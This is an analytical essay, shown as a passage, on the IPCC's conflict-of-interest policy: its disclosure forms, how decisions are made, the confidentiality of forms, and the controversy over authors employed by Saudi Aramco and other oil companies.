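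- It set no minimum for other financial interests, whereas the adopted form asked only about those above US$10,000 a year.

People can therefore still answer "No" to everything without explanation. But the new form was a large improvement, because most of its questions were about facts. For example, a committee can check a "No" to the question about patents against the person's CV and a patent database.

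In the 2024 revision, the committee instead wanted a form that was clearer and easier to read, complete and judge, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024), which reports on international environmental talks. When the proposal came before the Panel in Sofia, Saudi Arabia called the changes unnecessary and sometimes confusing, and objected that the employment section mixed commercial appointments with other kinds. The United States was concerned about the words "governmental or non-governmental" in the same section. Germany supported the revision, saying that the form was meant to increase transparency and did not affect anyone's participation.

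The committee amended the form, and the Panel adopted the new version, which omits the disputed words. The employment question now refers to "a commercial entity or other organization" with an interest in the subject, and government posts appear under non-financial interests.

Shortening the form weakened it in one respect. The 2016 form had separate questions on whether a person held a senior editorial role, sat on an advisory committee, or belonged to the board of a company, a non-profit organisation or an advocacy group. The 2024 form lists all of these in brackets as examples in a single question about whether the person has activities that outsiders could think might give rise to a conflict or the perception of one. A board member who is sure that no outsider would think so can now answer "No", where the 2016 form required a "Yes". This brings back some of the weakness of the original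 questions, though the examples make it harder to overlook a post altogether.

### One author's form

Suppose that Ruth Adeyemi, an invented professor of metallurgy at a public university, is about to become a lead author of a chapter on industry. She is an expert on making steel with hydrogen instead of coal. The IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form* (2024) begins with her contact details, her current employer and her role in the IPCC. Her answers under the nine headings might be:

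| Heading | Her answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Appointments and activity | Yes: she advises a committee of the UN climate convention on industrial technology |
| 2. Employment and consulting | Yes: she is a consultant to a steelmaker |
| 3. Research support | Yes: a hydrogen supplier pays for two doctoral students in her laboratory |
| 4. Investment interests | Yes: she has shares in a company that makes equipment for producing hydrogen |
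| 5. Intellectual property | Yes: she has a patent application pending for a furnace |
| 6. Public statements and positions | No: she gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry for a steel trade association, but the inquiry ended last year |
| 7. Non-financial interests | Yes: she edits a metallurgy journal |
| 8. Financial interests | No: she has none beyond those already listed |
| 9. Additional information | Her university pays her IPCC travel costs; a bank is paying her for a series of public talks on steel and climate; her adult son works for a coal-mining company |

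Her Working Group's bureau would learn from this that she has ties to companies her chapter could directly affect, and it could ask her about each of them.

The form does not require amounts, so it would not show whether she earns US$500 a year from the steelmaker or US$50,000, or whether her shares are worth a week's salary or more than her house. The guidance does call for "sufficient and explicit information", so a careful author may volunteer the figures, and the bureau can ask for them. But whether an interest could significantly impair someone's judgment often depends mainly on its size. Since the US$10,000 figure was removed in 2024, small interests also appear on the form, which does not distinguish them from large ones.

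The headings don't cover past employment either. If Adeyemi worked for an oil company for eleven years and left eighteen months ago, she has nothing to enter. The bureau would probably learn about the job from her CV, but the policy applies only to current interests. Her CV might not mention her evidence for the trade association. According to the background paper, in most fields the WHO relied on people to decide which of their interests were relevant, but it required them to report everything connected with the tobacco industry over the previous four years. The IPCC has no special rule for any industry. A similar rule for fossil fuels would have covered Adeyemi's job at the oil company.

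She can leave her pension fund, which owns shares in oil companies and steelmakers, off the form as long as it is broadly diversified and she has no control over it. This exemption is sensible, and most of the policies the task group examined also included it. One IPCC chapter could hardly change the value of such a fund, and listing its holdings would take a lot of work with no benefit. A fund that invested only in clean energy would not qualify, because it is not broadly diversified.

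One question asks whether the outcome of her work could "adversely affect" people with whom she has substantial common interests, such as adult children, siblings and close colleagues, but not whether it could benefit them. Her son's employer sells coal to steelmakers, so a chapter that favours hydrogen could hurt it. If he worked for the hydrogen supplier, the chapter could help him, and the question as written would not apply. She should still mention him, because the guidance tells people to declare the relevant interests of anyone in this group. The form also ends with a general question about anything else that might seem to affect her objectivity.

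Once she is appointed, Adeyemi has to report any changes every year. The declaration she signs also commits her to report changes promptly until the IPCC publishes the results or completes the work. If the steelmaker offered her a board seat halfway through the chapter, she would need to submit a new form without waiting for the annual update.

### Confidential forms

Her form would go to her Working Group's technical support unit. After the bureau reviewed it, the Secretariat would archive it. Nobody may use it for anything except conflict-of-interest questions without her consent. The Secretariat destroys forms five years after a cycle ends, so those from the sixth cycle, which ended in July 2023, are due to be destroyed in mid-2028. The WHO, by comparison, kept declarations for at least ten years.

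The IPCC must publish an author's conflict only when it allows someone with an unresolvable conflict to stay because of a unique contribution. Otherwise the public gets only the committee's conclusions. The committee's March 2026 report to the Panel, IPCC (2026), states that it reviewed 46 annual updates from the Bureau and the Task Force's bureau, found them all in order and identified no conflict. The report does not mention how many of the 46 people had an interest to disclose, or of what kind.

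The case for confidentiality is partly about privacy. Adeyemi's form lists her investments, her clients and her son's employer, and her son never volunteered to take part. People may also be franker if only a few colleagues will read their answers. And since the IPCC does not pay its authors, it cannot ask as much of them as an employer could. A scientist who has seen how newspapers treated Pachauri's outside roles might well decline to write a chapter if the form were public.

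It is hard to tell how many would refuse, and the task group's background paper gives no figures. The IPCC does not seem short of candidates in general. Working Group III received 1,700 nominations for 60 places at the meeting to plan its next report, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. But those nominees were not asked to publish their finances, and some would be much harder to replace than others. Losing the only available specialist from a region with few climate researchers would damage the geographical balance that the policy is also supposed to protect.

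The argument for publishing the declarations is that outsiders cannot check the IPCC's judgments without them. If a bureau clears an author who consults for a steelmaker, readers do not learn of the consultancy. Publication would also help catch omissions. A former colleague could point out that the consultancy was missing from a public declaration, whereas the bureau has only the form, the CV and whatever its members happen to know. The forms are also destroyed, so if a contract comes to light ten years later, nobody will be able to establish whether the author disclosed it.

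Confidentiality can also leave an honest person without a defence. If a Chair today faced allegations like those against Pachauri, the IPCC would have a declaration on file but could release it only with the Chair's agreement.

The privacy argument is strong for family members, home addresses and the value of investments. It is much weaker for professional ties, many of which already appear on university websites, in patent registers or in the funding statements of journal articles. The IPCC could publish Adeyemi's consultancy, research sponsor, patent application and editorial post, and show the rest of the form only to the people who have to judge it. Some volunteers would still object, but readers could see the interests most likely to affect her chapter.

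## Who decides, and what they have found since 2012

Each Working Group's bureau, made up of its co-chairs and vice chairs, reviews the disclosure forms of the group's authors and review editors and decides whether they have a conflict of interest. The Conflict of Interest Committee does the same for the IPCC's leaders and candidates for their positions. In three rounds between 2013 and 2026, the committee reviewed 178 forms and found no conflicts.

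### An author's form

Ruth Adeyemi, the hypothetical metallurgist, has declared a consultancy with a steelmaker, research funding from a hydrogen supplier, shares in an equipment maker and a pending patent. Under the IPCC procedures in force, the bureau of Working Group III, which chooses the authors, must also evaluate her form before she can start work.

The bureau must decide whether she has a conflict "that cannot be resolved". If anything on the form worries its members, they must give her a chance to discuss it with them. Where appropriate, the government that nominated her gets the same chance. That government would presumably then learn some of what is on the form, which is otherwise confidential.

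The bureau and Adeyemi then look for a way to resolve the conflict. The procedures give two examples:

- **Divestment.** She could sell her shares. Ending the consultancy would have much the same effect, because the policy covers only current interests. The research money is harder to give up, since it pays for two doctoral students.
- **Recusal.** She could stay out of discussions and decisions that touch her interests. This works well for an author with a narrow interest in a broad chapter. It works badly for Adeyemi, whom the bureau wants for her knowledge of hydrogen steelmaking, the subject she would have to avoid.

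The procedures do not specify what recusal requires of an author, so each bureau has to decide. Adeyemi might be allowed to draft the passage on furnaces for colleagues to check, or she might have to leave the room whenever they discuss it.

If the bureau concludes that nothing will resolve the conflict, Adeyemi cannot take part unless she qualifies for the exception for a unique contribution. She can ask the Conflict of Interest Committee to review the decision, but she must comply with it in the meantime. The procedures set no deadline for the review, and the committee has to meet only once a year, so her colleagues could finish the first draft before she wins.

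The bureau can also refer a question to the committee without waiting for a complaint. It evaluates the annual updates the same way as the original forms and reports to the committee once a year on how it has handled conflicts.

### The exception for a unique contribution

In exceptional circumstances, an author with an unresolvable conflict may stay, but only if the author provides a "unique contribution" to the report and the IPCC can manage the conflict so that it does not harm the report. The Working Group's bureau should refer such cases to the committee. If the committee lets the author stay, it must publish the conflict and the reasons for its decision.

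The task group's IPCC proposal of April 2011 had a similar waiver and explained it more fully. The waiver was typically meant for specialised fields with few available experts, and for people whose knowledge was "particularly valuable". The Panel kept the words "unique contribution" but dropped the explanation. A strict reading of those words would make the exception almost unusable. The US National Academies required that nobody with comparable qualifications be available, and the task group's IPCC background paper noted that this may be impossible to prove about everyone in the world. Adeyemi would not qualify on a strict reading, since other people understand hydrogen steelmaking, but she might on a looser one, as the only available specialist from her region.

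In other respects the Panel's version is stricter than the proposal. The proposed waiver would have been open to anyone under the policy, including the Chair, whereas the Panel's exception is only for authors and seems to exclude review editors. The Panel also added the duty to publish reasons, although it removed the word "promptly".

Publishing exceptions lets readers judge them for themselves, but it also gives authors and bureaus a reason to avoid them. An author will usually prefer to recuse herself privately rather than have a notice about her finances published, and a bureau may prefer to decide that a doubtful interest is not a conflict. A lack of published exceptions would therefore be weak evidence that few authors have serious conflicts.

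### A candidate for the Bureau

Suppose that Adeyemi's government nominates her to be a co-chair of Working Group III instead. Her form and CV go to the Secretariat, and the Conflict of Interest Committee reviews them before the election. The procedure for the Task Force's bureau is the same. A government can also nominate someone orally at the election session, and the nominee must then submit a CV and form there (IPCC, 2020). The committee may have only hours or days to review them.

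The committee must consult the candidate and explore the same remedies as a Working Group's bureau would. If it finds a conflict that she cannot resolve, she is not eligible for election and cannot use the exception. This is reasonable, because a co-chair influences the whole volume and another candidate for a leadership post is usually easier to find than another specialist in a narrow field. Once elected, she would report changes every year and the committee would review them.

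Adeyemi could ask the IPCC Bureau to review the committee's finding, but this is a poor safeguard for a candidate. The finding binds her until the Bureau takes up her request at its next session, and by then the election would probably be over. The person elected in her place would then be a member of the Bureau reviewing her case.

The committee's elected members also sit on the Bureau. The committee's working rules, IPCC (2016), bar a member from reviewing a decision by that member's own Working Group bureau. The procedures contain no similar rule for the Bureau and only stop people from considering cases about themselves, so the committee's elected members could help review their own finding.

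### Three designs for the judge

The table compares the IAC's senior official and the task group's five outsiders with the committee of insiders that the Panel adopted.

| | IAC, 2010 | Task group, April 2011 | Panel, November 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the leaders | A senior official, perhaps a new executive director | Five people, preferably experienced in conflict-of-interest matters | All elected members of the Executive Committee, and two legal experts |
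| Who chooses the judges | Not specified | The heads of WMO and UNEP, after consulting scientific bodies | The Panel elects the executives; UNEP and WMO appoint the lawyers |
| Who judges a doubtful case about an author | The same official | The five outsiders | The Working Group's bureau, unless it refers the case |
| If the judges disagree | Does not arise | Majority vote | Members should reach consensus; on urgent matters the committee's chair may decide |

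A single official could apply one standard across all the Working Groups without waiting for a meeting. The background paper describes a similar arrangement at the National Academies, where the executive office and the general counsel's office made the decisions. The weakness is that an official who worked for the IPCC would have to tell its Chair to give up a directorship.

According to the background paper, governments disagreed about who should sit on the committee. The task group chose outsiders because they would be somewhat independent of the IPCC's own decision-making. WMO and UNEP could also appoint them faster than the IPCC could set up any of the alternatives, which mattered with an assessment under way. An ethics officer in the Secretariat would have advised them, and they could have hired a firm to help. The task group expected more argument about this part of its proposal.

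The Panel chose insiders for the committee. IISD, the research institute that publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, reports that delegates at Kampala also added an appeals procedure and a rule that people must withdraw from discussions of their own conflicts. The withdrawal rule was essential because most of the committee's members were themselves subject to its review.

The case for the adopted design is reasonable. The IPCC's leaders understand the science well enough to see whether a company's grant bears on a chapter. They also have the standing to persuade a colleague to step aside, and they can serve on the committee without new appointments.

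However, thirteen of the original fifteen members belonged to the leadership. Under the working rules, members must withdraw from any case about a person with whom they have "a close professional or other connection". The vice chairs and co-chairs all work closely with the IPCC's Chair, so in a case about the Chair, applying the rule strictly would leave only the two lawyers. A quorum of the fifteen was ten, so the committee can function only if its members read the rule loosely.

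The designs differ just as much in how they handle authors, who greatly outnumber the leaders. Under the April proposal, a Working Group's bureau would have reviewed the forms first, because scientific communities have different professional practices. It would then have sent the outsiders every case of a possible real or apparent conflict. Under the adopted procedures, the bureau decides such cases itself and is expected to refer one only if it wants to keep an author whose conflict it cannot resolve.

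### The Expert Advisory Group

At Kampala the Panel kept a role for outsiders but weakened it. It created an Expert Advisory Group of three people with experience of conflicts of interest, at least one of whom had to know about expert assessments. The heads of WMO and UNEP chose them jointly. Under the IPCC procedures of 2011, the group could act only when asked. It could then review the forms of Bureau members and candidates, advise the committee and the Working Groups, and guide individuals who were unsure about their position. Its advice was not binding.

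The committee had asked for help twice by 2015. In October 2013 it asked for advice about Bureau members who also took part in climate negotiations, and about the disclosure form, which was uninformative. In 2015 it asked whether its members should judge disclosure forms from people running against them for office.

The advisers answered the second request in August 2015, two months before the election. They said members should not review their rivals' forms, and the committee agreed. The committee also encouraged members to withdraw when it considered candidates nominated by their own governments. Hoesung Lee, who had chaired the committee since its first meeting in March 2012, handed over to his vice-chair, Ismail ElGizouli, for the elections. ElGizouli, then acting Chair of the IPCC, stepped down as committee chair during the session, and Taka Hiraishi took over.

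This was good advice about rivalry. The committee's original working rules mentioned business ties and close professional connections but not rivalry, and the 2016 version still does not mention it.

In a review prepared for the Panel in March 2016, the IPCC questioned whether the group should continue in its existing form, because the committee had consulted it only a few times. In September a sub-committee proposed abolishing it. According to the IPCC paper, the three advisers cost 15,000 Swiss francs a year in total, there was "no contentious issue" that required them, and the IPCC could hire a consultant if it needed one.

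The Panel agreed at Bangkok in October 2016 and removed the group from the procedures.

The saving was small, and the lack of contentious issues was a weak argument. The advisers could examine a case only if someone asked them to, and for cases about the leadership the request would usually come from the committee. The committee might rarely consult them because it had no difficult cases, or because it cleared difficult cases without much discussion. Individuals also lost a source of independent guidance, and the current form refers people with questions to the Secretariat's legal officer.

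### Other amendments

The sub-committee had also tried to cut the committee from fifteen members to eight, with a quorum of six. Members found it hard to meet, and in March 2014 the committee called off a teleconference because too few could attend, according to its IPCC report. The eight members would have been the committee's chair and vice-chair, one co-chair from each of the three Working Groups and the Task Force, and the two lawyers. The lawyers would have held a quarter of the seats, up from two in fifteen, but the leadership would still have had a large majority.

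The Panel kept the full committee but made attendance easier by dropping a requirement in the original working rules, IPCC (2012), to meet in person at least once a year. A meeting "in person or otherwise" is now enough.

The IPCC's 2016 text contains two further changes. The committee, instead of the Bureau, now evaluates the staff who support the Synthesis Report, which draws together the findings of an assessment. The Panel also added a rule that a bureau must evaluate authors' forms before the authors start work.

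That second change is less of an improvement than it seems, because a bureau could now appoint an author first and evaluate the form afterwards. The original text placed the evaluation under the heading of review "prior to appointment". The heading is still there, but the new sentence only requires the evaluation to happen before work starts. Removing someone whose appointment has been announced is awkward, which may put pressure on the people evaluating the form.

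The rules on who decides have been the same since 2016. The amendments of 2014 and 2024 dealt with the form and its guidance, not the decision-making procedures. In March 2026 the Panel discussed a review of its procedures. The Bureau had proposed twelve topics, including the timing of conflict-of-interest checks and guidance on them. The IPCC's legal officer advised that the Panel could deal with any of the twelve through guidance or changes in practice, but that an amendment would be effective for the topic of conflict-of-interest checks. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that Sweden and Belgium wanted to give conflicts of interest priority, and that Norway said it was important to get the policy right. Governments could not agree on how to organise the review and left it to future sessions.

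### The record

The 2016 review describes the committee's first ten meetings. The committee's latest IPCC report covers its 26th, held in Geneva on 26 February 2026. The main rounds were:

| Date | What the committee reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 45 forms from members of the Bureau and the Task Force's bureau | No conflict; it asked one member for more detail and cleared that person by July |
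| October 2013 | Annual updates | All in order; it asked one co-chair for a revised form and found no conflict the following April |
| September 2014 | Annual updates | All in order |
| October 2015 | 87 forms from candidates, and others from people nominated during the session | No conflict |
| February 2026 | 46 annual updates for 2025 | No conflict |

At the February 2026 meeting the committee also considered the reports for 2025 from the bureaux of the three Working Groups and the Task Force, which identified no conflicts either. The table includes no case in which the committee ruled a candidate ineligible or an author stayed under the exception.

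The committee followed up two of the forms in 2013. It also advised the co-chair to keep out of some climate negotiations, even though it had cleared her. In 2015 it found "a few issues" with candidates and resolved them before the voting, but the review does not describe them. A candidate may have resigned from a board, or may only have explained an unclear entry. The committee would have reported the same result in either case, because it asks whether a conflict remains that the person cannot resolve. A finding of "no conflict" can therefore include conflicts that people have already dealt with.

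These rounds are only part of the committee's work. It held fifteen meetings between October 2015 and February 2026, a period that includes the whole of the sixth assessment. The Panel also had a committee report on its agenda in October 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). A conflict found at one of those fifteen meetings would not appear in the table, so the table does not show that the committee has never found one.

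### Why there were no findings

The 2015 round is the most informative, because it was the largest and involved new candidates as well as serving members. If one candidate in twenty had an unresolved conflict and the committee was certain to spot it, the chance of 87 clean forms would be about one in ninety. If only one in a hundred had one, the chance would be about 40 per cent. So either unresolved conflicts were rare among the candidates, or the committee was missing them or not counting them.

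Unresolved conflicts of interest may well have been rare. Governments know that candidates must file a form, and have little reason to nominate someone who might be ruled ineligible in front of the whole Panel. A scientist with a valuable stake in an energy company may not want the post, or may sell the stake first. Other candidates can resolve a problem once the committee raises it. A system that worked this way would produce clean reports every year, and it would be unfair to treat those reports as evidence that it was failing.

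The other explanation is that the committee interprets "conflict" too narrowly and that its members are too close to the people they judge. The policy's unclear definition leaves room for a narrow reading. The bureaux have the same freedom when they judge authors' conflicts, and Working Group III has accepted an employee of the oil company Saudi Aramco as an author. Colleagues who work together for years also have a reason to give each other the benefit of the doubt.

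The IPCC's own review lends some support to this second explanation. It concluded that the committee had "delivered what it was expected to deliver" but had worked from "very limited information". It described the repeated complaints about the forms as a sign of "uneasiness with the system". The early results, which rest on the three-question form, are therefore weak evidence that the leaders had no conflicts.

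The 2025 result deserves more weight because it is based on the more detailed form. Self-selection could plausibly explain the Bureau's clean result, but because of the committee's make-up, outsiders have to take its word for this. The clean result for authors is harder to interpret because there are far more of them, the bureaux choose them for specialist knowledge that companies also pay for, and the committee's report omits the number of forms the bureaux examined.

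The IPCC could settle much of this without naming anyone. It could publish how many people declared a relevant interest, by type of interest and role, and how many of them the bureaux cleared, how many sold an asset or withdrew from a discussion, and how many left. It could also count the nominees who dropped out after receiving the form. If many people declared interests, a fair number of sales and recusals would suggest that screening works, while almost no action would suggest that the threshold for finding a conflict is too high.

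If people declared few interests, that would be harder to interpret, because they might have few or might be leaving some out. The IPCC could check a sample of forms against patent registers, company records and the funding statements in journal articles.

The best test of the committee and the bureaux would be to have outside specialists decide a sample of past cases, using forms with the names removed and without knowing the original outcomes. If the specialists reached the same decision in nearly every case, the complaint that the leadership judges itself would be much weaker. The confidentiality rules might require the consent of the people concerned. For the sixth assessment, the IPCC would also have to act before the Secretariat destroys the files in mid-2028.

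## Authors employed by oil and gas companies

At least two authors on the IPCC's next reports work for Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state-owned oil company. The Working Groups' bureaux have found no conflict of interest for any author. But one of the two, the economist Mustafa Babiker, is helping to lead a chapter on policies for cutting emissions, and under the most natural reading of the IPCC's policy, his job gives him a conflict. The evidence that oil-company authors have ever slanted a report is thin.

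### From the third assessment to the sixth

Oil-company staff have been authors and editors of IPCC reports since the organisation began, according to the American news site Truthout. Brian Flannery of ExxonMobil, for example, was a lead author in Working Group III for the third assessment, published in 2001. The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy at the time, so it did not have to decide whether his job was compatible with the role.

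The IPCC already had a conflict-of-interest policy that critics could appeal to when it was preparing its 2018 special report on 1.5°C of global warming. In a letter to the Chair and the Bureau, 108 civil society organisations objected that the report's authors included senior employees of ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco. One of the signatories summarised the letter in the Council of Canadians' *108 civil society groups raise industry conflict of interest alarms*. The groups argued partly that oil industry staff should have no part in assessing climate action because the industry had lobbied against it.

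ExxonMobil held more patents on capturing and storing carbon than any other company, and claimed an interest in a quarter of the world's existing carbon capture facilities. The special report had to compare routes to 1.5°C, some of which relied on carbon capture far more than others. In their letter, the groups concluded that the ExxonMobil author had a strong financial interest in promoting certain routes, and asked the IPCC to deal with the conflict through its own processes.

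The patents and facilities belonged to ExxonMobil, though, and the letter is rather quick to attribute the company's interest to its employee. The IPCC kept both Haroon Kheshgi of ExxonMobil and Babiker of Saudi Aramco, and the finished report lists them among its lead authors.

Babiker had a bigger role in the sixth assessment, as one of two coordinating lead authors of a chapter on cross-sector perspectives in Working Group III's April 2022 report. Among other things, the chapter assessed ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air, which could allow the world to go on burning more oil. A long-serving Chevron employee was a review editor for the chapter on energy systems. Review editors can decide how hard to press the authors for a proper answer to a critical comment, though they do not write the text.

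Julia Steinberger, an ecological economist at the University of Lausanne and a lead author of the same report, told Truthout that none of this was secret, because authors have to disclose their affiliations. She objected that disclosure does not remove the interest, since someone can fill in the form correctly and still put their employer's interests ahead of the science.

She had already raised this with Babiker. *Pracownicy giganta naftowego piszą kluczowy raport klimatyczny?* (2026), an article in the Polish newspaper *Rzeczpospolita*, retells a story she told the *Guardian* about her first time working on an IPCC report. At breakfast she sat down with a stranger, who introduced himself as Mustafa Babiker of Saudi Aramco. She asked whether that wasn't a conflict of interest. As she remembers it, he replied that he had declared the connection on the IPCC's form.

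That was a fair answer for an author to give. The policy required him to declare his job and left others to decide whether it mattered. They evidently decided he could stay, but the policy did not oblige them to explain why.

### Babiker's appointment to the seventh assessment

The next dispute began before the IPCC had chosen its authors. Mathiesen (2025) reported in *Saudis, US drive strife inside global climate science body* that in June 2025 critics close to the IPCC were denouncing Babiker's proposed appointment as "political capture". A Saudi spokesperson replied that the kingdom, like other members, worked constructively to ensure that the IPCC's reports reflected rigorous science.

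The following month the news organisation POLITICO obtained a note circulated in the committee selecting the authors. A forum post by hatrack (2025), *IPCC Proposes Including 18-Year Veteran Of Saudi Aramco As Climate Report Author*, reproduces part of POLITICO's report. The note proposed Babiker as one of three coordinating lead authors for a chapter. POLITICO called him a qualified academic with a long record of IPCC work.

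The IPCC confirmed Babiker's appointment in August. *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report* (Mathiesen, 2025) described him as a Sudanese economist, nominated by the Saudi government, who had worked for Aramco for almost two decades. His chapter covers "policies, governance, and international cooperation" for reducing fossil fuel use and emissions, according to illuminem's article of the same title.

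In September 2026 the *Guardian*, the French newspaper *L'Humanité* and three other European news organisations published an investigation of the whole author team. As Rzeczpospolita describes it, reporters went through the biographies of 223 lead authors in Working Group III and picked out 20 cases that raised concerns about conflicts of interest. More than half involved Saudi institutions. The cases differ a good deal in strength:

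- Two authors work for Saudi Aramco itself: Babiker, and Diego Armando Moya Pinta, who has been a scientist there since 2022. Moya Pinta is one of 14 lead authors of the chapter on energy systems.
- Five work for the King Abdullah Petroleum Studies and Research Center (KAPSARC), a research institute that the Saudi government funds and the Saudi energy minister chairs. One of its stated aims is to develop the country's energy sector. No institution has more authors in the Working Group, though Imperial College London and an institute near Vienna have as many.
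- Zain Yamani, a professor at a Saudi university and another author of the energy systems chapter, did joint research with an Aramco division while working for the IPCC. The resulting paper, with two Aramco scientists as co-authors, came out in July 2026.

Aramco's employees are the clearest cases. KAPSARC does not sell oil, and its researchers may have more freedom than company staff, but its chairman is the minister responsible for the country's oil. Joint research is a weaker case still, since university engineers often work with companies. The importance of Yamani's project depends on who paid for it and how closely it relates to what he is writing for the IPCC.

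Some later accounts blur these categories. Moravanský (2026) writes in the Czech article *Fosilní korporace tají fakta o změně klimatu* that at least twelve authors besides Babiker work or have worked for Aramco. According to Rzeczpospolita's fuller account, that group also includes people with ties to other Saudi institutions and other oil and gas companies.

Moya Pinta's case also shows how hard it is for outsiders to count such authors. The IPCC's public list gives his affiliation only as Imperial College London, where he has an honorary post. Tandon (2025) analysed that list for the climate news site Carbon Brief in *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* and found 13 authors at Saudi institutions, one of them from Aramco, but warned that the IPCC might not have listed every affiliation. Moya Pinta may well have declared his job on his disclosure form,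 so its omission from the list is not evidence that he concealed it. But the form is confidential, so a reader who relied on the IPCC's website would not know that he works for an oil company.

The IPCC told *L'Humanité* that it had identified no conflicts of interest. It added that professional affiliations alone are not a conflict and that the situations the journalists had raised could be resolved, according to *11 investigadores del IPCC, señalados por sus vínculos con Arabia Saudita* (Agracia, 2026), a Spanish blog post that carried a French report of the exchange.

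Those last two points are hard to reconcile, since a situation without a conflict should not need resolving. The IPCC may have meant that the bureaux looked into potential conflicts, which authors have to disclose, and were satisfied. Or the authors may have agreed to some remedy, after which the bureaux recorded no conflict. For an employee, the equivalent of selling shares would be leaving the company, which Babiker has not done. He could have agreed to stay out of certain discussions, but the IPCC has not disclosed any such arrangement, and it would be odd for somebody leading a chapter on how to reduce fossil fuel use.

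Babiker still appears to be in post, as Moravanský described him in mid-October 2026 as one of the report's lead authors. According to the IPCC's *AR7 Climate Change*, the Working Group's second authors' meeting was due in Riyadh in May, but governments have yet to settle when the report will come out. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that they failed to agree on a timetable for the sixth time running at a meeting in Ethiopia in October. Babiker will therefore probably have to update his form at least once more before the chapter is finished, and the bureau could reconsider his position then.

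### The argument for excluding them

The critics mostly assert that the conflict is obvious. Spelled out in the policy's own terms, their argument has four steps:

1. Employment is one of the financial interests listed in the policy.
2. The employer's revenue depends on the subject of the author's chapter.
3. A reasonable person could therefore doubt the author's objectivity.
4. So the author has a conflict of interest, which the IPCC must either resolve or allow through a public exception.

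The first step is correct, but it does not show that every job with an interested company is a conflict. The IPCC policy gives employment as an example of an interest to disclose if it is significant and relevant. An Aramco chemist who assessed how ice cores record ancient temperatures would have the same employer as Babiker and a much weaker conflict, if any. The IPCC is therefore right that an affiliation alone does not establish a conflict. Whether there is one also depends on the chapter the person worked on, and the IPCC's reply did not discuss the chapters.

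How strong the second step is depends on what the author is assessing. It is strong for Babiker, since a company that earns its money from oil would lose if governments adopted effective policies against using it. It is also strong for Moya Pinta, whose chapter assesses how far the whole energy sector could cut its emissions. For the 1.5°C report, ExxonMobil stood to gain from one particular technology, a narrower interest that is easier to identify.

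The IPCC left the requirement of a direct effect on a financial interest out of its definition of a conflict of interest. A defender could still argue that a chapter affects Aramco's revenue only if governments act on it, since IPCC authors assess published research and may not tell governments what to do. But the reports exist to inform governments' decisions on climate change, so the possibility that governments will act on them should not be dismissed. The defender's argument would carry some weight at the US National Academies, which look for a direct and predictable effect on a financial interest. On a broad energy study, the Academies might also treat an oil company's employee as merely a possible source of bias, like the aerospace employee in their old guidance.

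Steinberger doubted the arrangement after learning who Babiker worked for, and 108 organisations had similar doubts about the 1.5°C report. Rzeczpospolita reports that Kevin Elliott, a research ethics specialist at Michigan State University, told the *Guardian* he thought a case like Moya Pinta's should definitely fall under the IPCC's conflict rules.

However, the fourth step does not follow from the third. Under the policy, a reasonable person's doubt establishes only a potential conflict, which the author only has to disclose. Babiker says he disclosed his.

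If outsiders' doubts were enough to disqualify an author, oil companies could use the conflict-of-interest policy to remove climate scientists as easily as campaigners could use it to remove oil-company staff. Friederike Otto, a scientist who studies how far global warming contributes to particular weather disasters, faced such doubts when she joined the IPCC's seventh assessment. E&E News' *Climate critics try to discredit IPCC author* reports that Energy in Depth, the advocacy arm of an American oil producers' association, took up criticism by Roger Pielke Jr. and warned that supporters of climate lawsuits could hijack the IPCC's neutral assessments. Otto replied that her critics had taken some of her comments out of context.

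The argument for exclusion is stronger without the reasonable person standard. It can rest instead on the definition of an actual conflict, under which the bureau should ignore the author's character and ask whether two decades of employment at an oil company, and the hope of keeping the job, could significantly impair someone's judgment of policies to reduce the use of oil. It is hard to see how the answer could be no. The policy rules out the usual reassurance that this particular economist is honest and well respected, even if it is true.

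The best defence relies on the policy's sentence about "a direct and material gain". Babiker's salary presumably does not rise if his chapter favours oil, so under a narrow reading he has nothing direct to gain. The bureau may also know things that outsiders do not, such as whether his contract guarantees his independence. Such a guarantee would protect him from instructions, but not from the ordinary wish to stay on good terms with an employer. The broader reading of the definition is more sensible, and under it both Aramco employees seem to have a conflict. This is less certain for the KAPSARC researchers, and establishing a conflict for somebody like Yamani would require more facts.

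A finding of conflict would not automatically remove any of these authors. The bureau might, for instance, move an oil-company economist to a chapter less related to oil.

### Expertise, teamwork, review and balance

Defenders of industry authors make four arguments. Each has some merit, but the policy supports them less than the defenders might expect.

Expertise is the most persuasive reason to include authors employed by oil and gas companies. Companies know what it costs to drill a storage well or run a capture plant, while academics may have only published estimates to go on. The InterAcademy Council thought the IPCC could learn more from companies about cutting emissions. Under the policy, an author's expertise doesn't affect whether they have a conflict of interest, but it matters later, when the IPCC considers an exception for someone with a unique contribution.

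The IPCC can also use company expertise without making company employees responsible for a chapter. Employees can comment on drafts as expert reviewers or supply a passage as contributing authors, and neither role requires a disclosure form. The need for expertise is a stronger argument for including an engineer who explains how a carbon capture plant performs than an economist who helps decide how the chapter should weigh carbon capture against using less energy. The engineer might be well suited to the role of contributing author.

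Defenders can also point out that chapters are written by teams. Moya Pinta has 13 fellow lead authors, and Babiker shares the leadership of his chapter with two others. A slanted paragraph would have to get past colleagues who know the literature, some of whom are likely to be suspicious of oil companies. This limits what one person can do, although coordinating lead authors have more say than the rest over how a chapter is organised. But the IPCC's conflict policy for authors suggests that it doesn't consider teamwork a sufficient safeguard. Teamwork also limits the influence of an author who owns shares in a solar company, and the policy still requires that author's interest to be resolved.

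Open review is a further safeguard, but the lead authors decide the final text, and the false claim about Himalayan glaciers stayed in even though two reviewers had questioned it. Reviewers are also better at spotting a false statement than at noticing that a chapter gives two pages to one area of research and only two sentences to another.

The last reply is that a balanced team needs people from industry. O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck (2024) found in *Inside the IPCC* that the IPCC deliberately chooses authors with different backgrounds to "introduce multiple biases" and reach agreement through disagreement. They followed the sixth assessment for five years, attending twelve authors' meetings and conducting more than 200 interviews.

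But the policy prescribes balance as a remedy for bias, and employment is a conflict of interest. A team can correct for an economist who sincerely believes that carbon capture has a great future by adding one who doesn't. Adding a renewable-energy company's employee to offset an oil company's would leave the chapter with two people whose employers have a stake in what it says. To get an industry perspective, the bureau could look for a retired petroleum engineer or an academic who has long studied oil companies. They could bring much of the same outlook without currently working for the industry, although their knowledge may be less up to date.

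### What the drafters expected

The task group that drafted the policy in 2011 did not want to keep business out. Its background paper for the IPCC (2011) mentions business participation twice, in different contexts.

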